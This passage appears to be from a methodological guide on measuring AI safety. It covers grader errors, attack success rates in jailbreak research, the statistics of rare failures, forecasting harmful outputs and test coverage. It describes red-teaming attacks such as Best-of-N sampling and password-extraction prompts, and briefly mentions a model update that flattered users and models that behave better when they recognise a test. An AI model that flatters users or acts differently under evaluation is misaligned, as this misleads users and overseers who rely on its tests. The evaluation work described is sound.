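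Abed and colleagues found similar trouble in Arabic. Trained experts tried to get unsafe replies out of seven models and rated the results. GPT-4o, grading the same replies, was right about 50% of the time and caught about 22% of the unsafe ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 replies were unsafe, close to the share the experts found for most of the models. The grader would catch 110 of them. To be right 500 times in all, it would have to pass 390 of the safe replies and wrongly flag the other 110. A flagged reply would then be no more likely to be unsafe than an unflagged one. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer graders may do better, but a team would need labels in the language it cares about to know. Among Alloula and colleagues' graders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean but seventh in Japanese.

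Attacks make grading harder because they produce strange text. Schwinn and colleagues used 6,642 human labels to test four graders on replies from models under attack, and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. This is partly because people labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any grader would get right. The result therefore doesn't show that graders are useless on all output from attacked models, but it does mean that many reported "successful attacks" did not succeed.

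Li and colleagues compared two model graders with three people and found that the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. The comparison covered 1,600 scores, but these came from only 80 outputs, each scored on 20 principles. Agreement was also fairly easy to reach if most of those scores were low, as they were in the study as a whole.

False alarms matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 replies, and its grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 replies, the grader will flag about 109, and only nine of them will be harmful, so the measured harm rate will be about eleven times the true rate. A team that wants to verify a rate of one in 1,000 with this grader needs people to read every flagged reply, and they would still miss the one harmful reply that the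 grader didn't flag.

### Graders that keep their own definition of safety

Developers often write their own safety policy into the grader's instructions and assume that the grader will apply it. Reynolds cites evidence against this assumption from Alloula and colleagues, who tested 13 graders, three of them built specifically for safety. Graders given altered definitions of safety changed about 5% of their verdicts, but they should have changed more than 15%.

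The researchers used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. People had labelled each one with a category and severity as well as a verdict, so the researchers could work out the right answer under any policy. One altered policy treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a listed subject as unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. The graders mostly kept to their usual verdicts under the altered policies. When the researchers removed the definition, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the graders had already been using one learned in training.

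Alloula and colleagues tested whether the graders were just bad at following instructions by giving them an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most graders scored above 95% on texts about sport and other harmless subjects. Some, including the Claude models, got at least 15% wrong when the policy required them to call truly harmful requests safe. When the researchers kept the altered safety policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 2" and "category 1", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts.

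Neutral labels do not reliably make verdicts more accurate, though. On one altered policy, they raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) from 57.5% to 68.1% for requests. On the stricter policy, when the graders judged replies as well as requests, they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

The graders did use some of the information they were given, since short explanations of recent slang improved their performance on 194 English requests that depended on it. They seem to apply new facts more readily than values that differ from those they were trained on. This resistance may be deliberate, because a safety model would be a poor safeguard if anyone could override its standards. Ordinary agreement tests won't reveal the problem, because the policies in those tests resemble what the graders already learned. A team with an unusual policy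 should check its grader on cases where that policy and a conventional one give different answers.

### Why attack success rates from different tests don't compare

Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is normally the share of *goals* achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, rather than the share of attacks that worked. Each goal may have taken one attempt or hundreds. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and both measure those quantities accurately. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

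Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older one. The new attack sampled 392 replies for each goal and kept the most promising, while the older one produced a single reply. As with retries, the number of attempts changes what the score measures. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the difference in attempts alone could produce a gap of that size. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. They also asked a smaller Llama 2 model the same plain questions 50 times each, with no attack but with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of the goals. The best specialised attack in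 an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different grader.

The goals may not be harmful either. In that earlier study, one "harmful" prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities.

Grader errors can distort a comparison even when the attempts and the goals match. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

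measured rate = recall × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α)

Recall here is the share of real successes that the grader recognises. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, with α = 0.5, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The grader overcounts successes on the first system and undercounts them on the second, perhaps because one system writes longer replies.

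When both error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

α = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This recovers 50% for both systems. The formula becomes unreliable when recall and the false-alarm rate are nearly equal, as they would be in the Arabic example above, because the denominator is close to zero and the grader's output carries almost no information about α.

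Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Best-of-N, one of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues studied, can make 10,000 attempts per request. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of the 10,000 replies, and the request would count as a successful attack even if every reply were harmless.

Attack success rates can still be used to compare two versions of a model if the goals, attempts and grader stay the same, and if someone checks the grader's errors on each version separately. Teams are likely to skip that last check because using the same grader seems fair, but a new version that refuses in a different style could pass or fail on style alone. Red teaming also remains useful for finding failures, since one confirmed success disproves the claim that attacks never succeed, however many attempts it took.

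### Binary labels or finer scores

A release decision is binary, so someone eventually has to turn the evidence into a yes or a no. Labelling each reply as acceptable or unacceptable forces them to decide early and in public what counts as acceptable. It also makes developers easier to hold to account, because an outsider can check whether a reply broke a written rule but would find it much harder to dispute a safety score of 3.8 out of 5.

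Graders also agree more often on binary labels. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with the labellers on harmful versus harmless 95% of the time, even though the labellers had used a five-level scale. In *Schützen*, GPT-4.1 matched people on about 85% to 90% of binary labels but only about half of ten-way labels. Some of that advantage is misleading, because two options leave less room for disagreement than ten, and a grader can score well by always choosing the more common label.

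A yes-or-no check discards information, including how severe each failure is. Abed and colleagues' experts rated replies on four levels. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 46% of the Arabic prompts, and 62% of those replies were in the worst category, for replies that directly facilitate serious harm. Binary labels would not distinguish GPT-4o from a model with the same pass rate but mostly mild failures. A regression test based on those labels would also pass a new version whose failures were more severe but no more frequent.

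A binary label also doesn't show why an output failed. Reynolds scores task success, compliance with policy, visible risk and the type of refusal separately. In the pilot, 46 of the 54 outputs complied with policy but only 36 fully succeeded at the task, so at least ten complied without fully succeeding. Those outputs need a different fix from ones that complete the task by breaking policy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) draws on a review of 373 studies and similarly recommends reporting capability, safe behaviour and a developer's openness separately instead of merging them into one safety score.

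Averaging finer scores can hide a serious failure, as it could in Maiorano's release system. Li and colleagues score each output from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on 20 principles. An output that scored 5 on child safety and 1 on everything else would average 1.2, which looks harmless. They therefore also take the worst score and call the output unsafe if that score is 4 or more. Averaging across replies can also hide a failure, because one refusal and one full set of instructions have the same average as two partial answers.

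For most safety tests, it is better to record detailed scores and apply a binary rule to them at the end, as Li et al. and Schwinn et al. both do. The rule should use the worst score, not the mean, and the team should set the rule in advance, like any other threshold. The detail is only worth recording where graders can agree on it. If two people can't reliably tell level 3 from level 4, a rule that depends on the difference will produce verdicts that vary with who graded.

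## What a run with no failures shows about rare failures

Suppose a developer gives a new model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used public set AdvBench, and a reliable grader finds every reply acceptable. A model that gives a harmful reply to one request in 1,000 would produce the same result 59% of the time, so the developer can't conclude that the true harm rate is zero.

### The rule of three

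Let *p* be the model's true harm rate on requests like these. If the replies are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are acceptable is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

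*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. For 520 requests it gives 0.58%, close to the exact solution of 0.57%, or one in 174. The rule is familiar in medicine, where a small trial may have no cases of a rare side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't show there is no risk.

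At ten million similar requests a day, a harm rate of 0.57% would mean about 57,000 harmful replies a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 57,000. To lower the bound to one a day, the developer would need 30 million clean trials, equal to three days of the model's traffic. Weaker claims need fewer trials. Showing that the online shop's chatbot invents a refund policy less than one time in ten takes 29 clean runs, though teams often use only three or five.

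An upper bound also can't show which of two models is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes sampling 2,000 runs each from a model before and after extra training meant to make it safer, and typically seeing no failures from either. The bound is then 0.15% for both, so the runs don't show whether the training helped.

The bound also holds only for requests and conditions like those in the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to make its tests resemble real use. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and grade the result. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which would still be 300 cases in ten million. For known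 kinds, their largest error on GPT-5.4 was 21-fold: they predicted 1.7 cases of a form of cheating per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated set-up and the live one, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

### How far a clean run should shift an opinion

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the same arithmetic from another direction, by calculating how much a clean run should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is *p*, or that it is only half that. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

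Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Λ is the probability of a run with no failures at the higher harm rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate before the run by Λ gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts and harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, Λ is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%. The same clean run is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate when the harm is common, but very weak evidence for it when the harm is rare.

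The table gives the number of clean, independent trials needed at four values of the higher rate.

| What the clean run achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would happen less than 5% of the time at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
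| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs the bottom row. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every row of the first column but only the top row of the second.

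Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, so a developer can't use the table to tell which column a real danger, such as help with biological weapons, belongs in. Kaur has published the code, and the arithmetic is easy to recheck. For example, ln 0.1 divided by ln(0.99/0.995) is 457.1, which rounds up to the table's 458. Kaur also chose to compare each harm rate with half that rate. If the comparison were with a model that never did harm, about half as many trials would shift the odds by the same factor.

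Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical limit, which is a judgement about budgets. With that many trials, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the paper recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for such harms. A large developer can go further, since Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, but ten times as many trials lowers that threshold only tenfold.

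A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run, depending on the failure rates being compared. Suppose the test has 520 replies and the two candidate rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. One harmful reply multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by 1.30. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, the two results are equally strong when the higher rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. Below that, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run, and the gap widens as the harm gets rarer. When the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, one failure nearly doubles the odds, while a clean run lowers them by about 0.3%.

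Above the crossing point, the clean run is the stronger evidence, but a single harmful reply can also favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1 in 100, the developer should expect about five harmful replies in 520, so seeing only one favours the lower rate almost as strongly as seeing none. Whatever the rates, a harmful reply that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can give it, while a clean run provides almost no information about whether it can.

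### Related prompts count for less

All of these figures treat each prompt as an independent trial, although prompts written from one template tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if results within a cluster are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For clusters of *m* prompts, the usual correction is

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

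With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts therefore count as about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate and recommends modelling the clusters directly. The beta-binomial, a standard model that lets the harm rate vary between clusters, gives about 1.2%, still twice the uncorrected bound. A run with no failures can't reveal the correlation because every result is the same, so testers have to estimate it from runs that contained failures, such as those of an earlier version.

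Repeated answers form clusters too. The shop's 1,000 replies are five answers to each of 200 questions. If the five answers to a question always agreed, the bound would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

A report should also make clear what its test counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced at least one reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful reply (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is what users experience.

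### When a whole campaign is one trial

An expert red-teamer who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial. If the expert started with a mistaken idea of the model's weak point, all hundred messages may share that mistake. A second trial means starting again with another person or another random seed, and with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the arithmetic in their own favour.

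One trial can still be worth a great deal. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a campaign finds harm in an unsafe model, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

If *q*<sub>1</sub> is 90% and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 10%, one campaign that finds nothing divides the odds by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if *q*<sub>0</sub> is 85%, because the attack gets something objectionable out of almost any model, even five campaigns that find nothing divide the odds by only 7.6. Kaur made up these numbers to illustrate the structure, but they show that a high success rate is not enough to make an attack a good test.

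To learn *q*<sub>1</sub>, testers need a positive control, which is a model that they know has the fault. Medical laboratories similarly run a sample that contains the virus to check that their test can detect it. If a red team finds a planted fault in only four campaigns out of ten, a campaign that finds nothing in the real model can at best multiply the odds that it has the fault by 0.6. The control results are only a sample, so even ten successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. A control may also overstate the method's success rate if the real model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

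### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers who write aircraft software faced the problem of rare failures decades earlier. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

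Testing can't confirm that a system fails as rarely as once every ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered such a system, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

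Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. For an observer who starts out with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another *t* hours without a failure is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. The same formula works for requests. After a clean test of one million requests, the chance of getting through a day of ten million without a failure would be 1 in 11. The starting assumption is debatable, but starting with more confidence doesn't remove the difficulty. An observer who tests for only a thousand hours and then gives the system an even chance of running a million hours without failure must have thought that almost as likely before the test.

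Other evidence could justify such a belief, but Littlewood and Strigini found each kind too weak on its own. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which is well short of near-certainty. Repairing every fault that testing exposes helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Combining several kinds of evidence gave more confidence, but not dramatically more.

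Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the redundant parts fail independently. For example, suppose three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If their failures are independent, the system should fail on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. A developer who puts a safety filter behind a language model and multiplies the two failure rates also assumes independence, but an attack that works on the model may well work on the filter too.

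Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real events. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception and noted that if a system receives only one input a month, testers could check it in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible. They added that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. For example, a grader that misses half of the harmful replies would double the upper bound on the failure rate that a clean run supports.

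The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that this limit is a fixed number such as 1 in 10,000.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, researchers can make it more common and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, they sample from an altered model that misbehaves often and give each harmful output a weight:

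weight = probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

A model's rate of rare harmful outputs can be estimated by sampling from an altered model that produces them more often. Each harmful output is weighted by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one, and safe outputs count as zero. The average estimates the real model's harm rate. For example, if 30% of the altered model's outputs are harmful and the real model is 3,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the altered model by shifting the real one's internal activity, and reports estimating rates of about 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. Direct sampling would need about 30,000 outputs with no failures just to put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000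 on the rate. The main risk is that the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the real one, so the samples miss some of the real model's failures.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in stages for inputs that produce increasingly severe behaviour, without changing the model. If a tenth of random prompts reach the first level of severity, a tenth of the prompts at that level reach the second, and so on, then one prompt in 10,000 reaches the fourth. Each stage needs only enough samples to estimate a proportion of about a tenth. They used this method to estimate how often 12 models produce excessively long replies, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how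 often the behaviour would occur in real use.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose to predict failures from near misses instead. A model that refuses a prompt once may still have a 1% chance of giving harmful instructions when it gets the same prompt again. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many replies. This gives a risk measurement for each prompt even if every reply in the run was acceptable.

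Small risks also add up over many prompts, as they do over repeated attacks. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one harmful reply is more likely than not.

To forecast the riskiest prompt in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line:

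ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for ψ gives the score that about one prompt in *n* will exceed. With 1,000 test prompts, the line describes how risk rises from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast for 100,000 prompts.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not for all.

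Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models from 2024 or earlier. In most tests, the "harmful output" was one specific sentence, which takes little computation to measure but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

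A smaller test sampled whole replies and checked them for a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases where no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but some later prompt did. This is useful warning of failures that an ordinary clean run would have missed, although the forecast still missed a quarter of them.

None of these experiments extrapolated more than a thousandfold or changed the kind of prompt, though attackers do change their prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset. The forecast of the risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models.

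An unrepresentative test set can cause this error even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same source. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted to it described only the ordinary prompts, and more careful fitting could not have revealed the others.

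The method can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to predict the maximum among 50,000, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five quantities they examined, including one much like the offensive-word risk. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a standard safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In one trial without safeguards, the forecasts became much more accurate, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They then restricted the training so that it could not improve the forecast by raising the risk. With that restriction, the average squared error and the highest leak probability both fell, the error by about 60-fold. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the attacks were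 of the same kinds as those in training.

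## What test coverage measures and what it leaves out

A test set that happens to contain no effective attacks, like some of Schwarzer and Niekum's, gives no sign that anything is missing. Testers use coverage to look for such gaps. It is a fraction:

coverage = items on a list that the tests exercise / all items on the list

Test coverage measures how much of a list of items the tests have touched. The items may be lines of code, neurons, topics or combinations of conditions. Even when the tests have touched every item, there can still be a fault in something the list omits or in an item the tests didn't check thoroughly.

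### Lines and branches

Suppose the online shop's payment software works out refunds with this function:

```
refund(price, days):
    amount = 0
    if days < 30:
        amount = price
    return amount
```

Line coverage is the percentage of lines that the tests run. A single test, in which a customer returns an $80 jacket after 10 days, runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the percentage of decision outcomes that the tests produce. This test produces one of the two outcomes, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a second test, with a return after 60 days, raises it to 100%.

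Both tests pass, but the function is wrong. The policy allows refunds within 30 days, yet a customer who returns the jacket on day 30 gets no refund. The tests run the comparison but don't include day 30, the only value for which "less than 30" and "30 or less" give different results. The function also has no code to stop a customer from claiming the same refund twice. Coverage can't reveal that omission because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run.

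Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage, since a line that no test runs could contain any fault. But code coverage is nearly useless for a trained model. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems it examined. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for every input. The model's behaviour depends on the numbers learned in training, which code coverage doesn't measure.

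### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed a different list. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single number. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above *t* for at least one input / all neurons

In the paper's example, a network that tells cars from faces has eight neurons. A photo of a red car activates five of them at a threshold of zero, so its neuron coverage is 62.5%. In the real networks, the single inputs that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

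Their tool, DeepXplore, generates inputs that raise the figure. It needs several models trained for the same task and a starting input that they all classify alike, such as a photo that three models call a car. It picks one model at random, then changes the photo in small steps to increase this sum:

(other models' confidence in "car") − λ<sub>1</sub> × (chosen model's confidence in "car") + λ<sub>2</sub> × (output of a neuron not yet activated)

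The two λs set how much weight each aim gets. The tool uses gradient ascent, calculating which change to each pixel raises the sum fastest. Constraints keep the photo realistic, for example by allowing only changes in brightness. When the chosen model disagrees with the others, the tool saves the photo as a test. As with a metamorphic test, nobody has to label the photo, because at least one model's answer must be wrong.

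DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 models, about one per second on a laptop. One steering model correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Its generated inputs also had 34.4% higher neuron coverage, on average, than the same number of random inputs.

These results don't show that coverage helped to find the errors. Most of the sum rewards disagreement between the models, so the tool would look for errors even without the coverage term. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this objection and attributes the reported successes to the search for fooling inputs rather than high coverage. Coverage measures divide a space into cells, and the paper reports fooling inputs throughout that space, so a tester may not need to reach any particular cell to find one.

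Neuron coverage can also miss errors caused by neurons activating together. In an example that Pei and colleagues use to argue for coverage, a network might mistake a clown for a car because the picture strongly activates both its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron. An ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car activates the second, so a photo of each would fully cover both neurons without testing them together.

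### The dispute over neuron coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether test suites with higher coverage expose more faults, measured by how often they fool a model. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attacks, which make small changes meant to fool a model. To each attack they added a term that pushes the neurons in a layer towards equal activity, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites for eight models.

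Testing eight models with two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 results. Only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of the 64 results. The average attack success rate was 65% without the extra term and 35% at its greatest weight.

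Some of that drop comes from the design, because an attack with two aims has less freedom to pursue either. More than half of the correlations were weak, and 36% were positive, so the evidence better supports the conclusion that there is no reliable link than the conclusion that coverage does harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making the measure the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless. They compare their result with earlier doubts about whether code coverage predicts how many defects a test suite finds in ordinary software.

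Coverage in their data also depends heavily on the threshold. On the unaltered images, average coverage fell from 85.6% at a threshold of 0 to 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. At a low enough threshold, a small suite can cover nearly everything. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%.

Defenders replied that the early measures were crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues argued that a threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output, and that counting neurons one by one ignores how they work together. Their replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses no threshold. It averages the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons in each layer, including each neuron's own variance, and then adds up the layers' averages. The value rises as the tests spread the outputs more widely. In their experiments,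 NLC outperformed the older measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC isn't really coverage. It has no maximum, so testers can't calculate a percentage covered or tell when to stop. It can also fall when someone adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. The network's last layer also accounted for more than 89% of the total in every case, so the other layers had little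 effect on the measure.

Most of this work used image models, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures, including NLC, on language models. Coverage rose with the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups and with the balance between categories in 30. But altered inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than altered inputs that didn't. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 3.35% or 4.56% more inputs that caused errors (the paper gives both figures).

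The models were old and small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models. Ren and colleagues also left out some measures based on combinations of neurons because the computation they require grows exponentially. On present evidence, neuron coverage can help a team notice that its tests are repetitive, but there is little to justify a gate that requires 95% neuron coverage.

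### Topics, languages and conversation lengths

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out that measures based on a network's structure take a lot of resources when developers keep retraining it, and recommend pairing them with measures that don't depend on the structure. For a chatbot, the obvious alternative is a list of the situations it will encounter.

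Suppose the shop sorts last year's chats into ten topics, and its 200 test questions cover eight of them, so topic coverage is 80%. If somebody splits "returns" into five narrower topics, all of them tested, coverage rises to 12 out of 14, or 86%, with no new tests. The shop could make coverage harder to inflate by weighting each topic by its share of real chats. The eight tested topics might account for 97% of chats, but the other 3% could include the most harmful mistakes, such as wrong advice about a faulty heater.

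Test coverage is measured against a list of topics, so a topic nobody thought to list doesn't lower the score. In 2025, OpenAI shipped an update that flattered users, and its release checks had no test for sycophancy. The CheckList trial suggested that listing topics to test is still worthwhile.

Languages are easy to list, but a suite may test each one too little, since one greeting in Polish is enough to count Polish as covered. Conversation length has no natural upper limit, so testers have to choose bands, such as one message, two to five, and so on up to "more than 50". The last band needs particular care because models can behave differently in long conversations than in short ones, and a suite of single questions doesn't test long conversations at all.

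### Combinations of conditions

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose the shop considers five conditions:

| Condition | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Topic | 10 |
| Language | 8 |
| Length of conversation | 5 |
| Customer's manner (calm, angry, confused, claims to be staff) | 4 |
| Policy look-up (works, is slow, fails) | 3 |

There are 10 × 8 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 combinations. With five replies each, the shop would have to grade 24,000 conversations, many of them long. A sixth condition with four values would raise that to 96,000.

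Pairwise testing is the usual compromise. The tests must include every *pair* of values, such as Polish with an angry customer or a failed look-up with a long conversation, but not every full combination. The five conditions have 343 such pairs, and each test includes ten of them, one for every pair of conditions. The shop needs at least 80 tests, because there are 80 pairs of topic and language and each test can include only one. A careful arrangement covers all 343 pairs with exactly 80 tests, or 1.7% of the full set.

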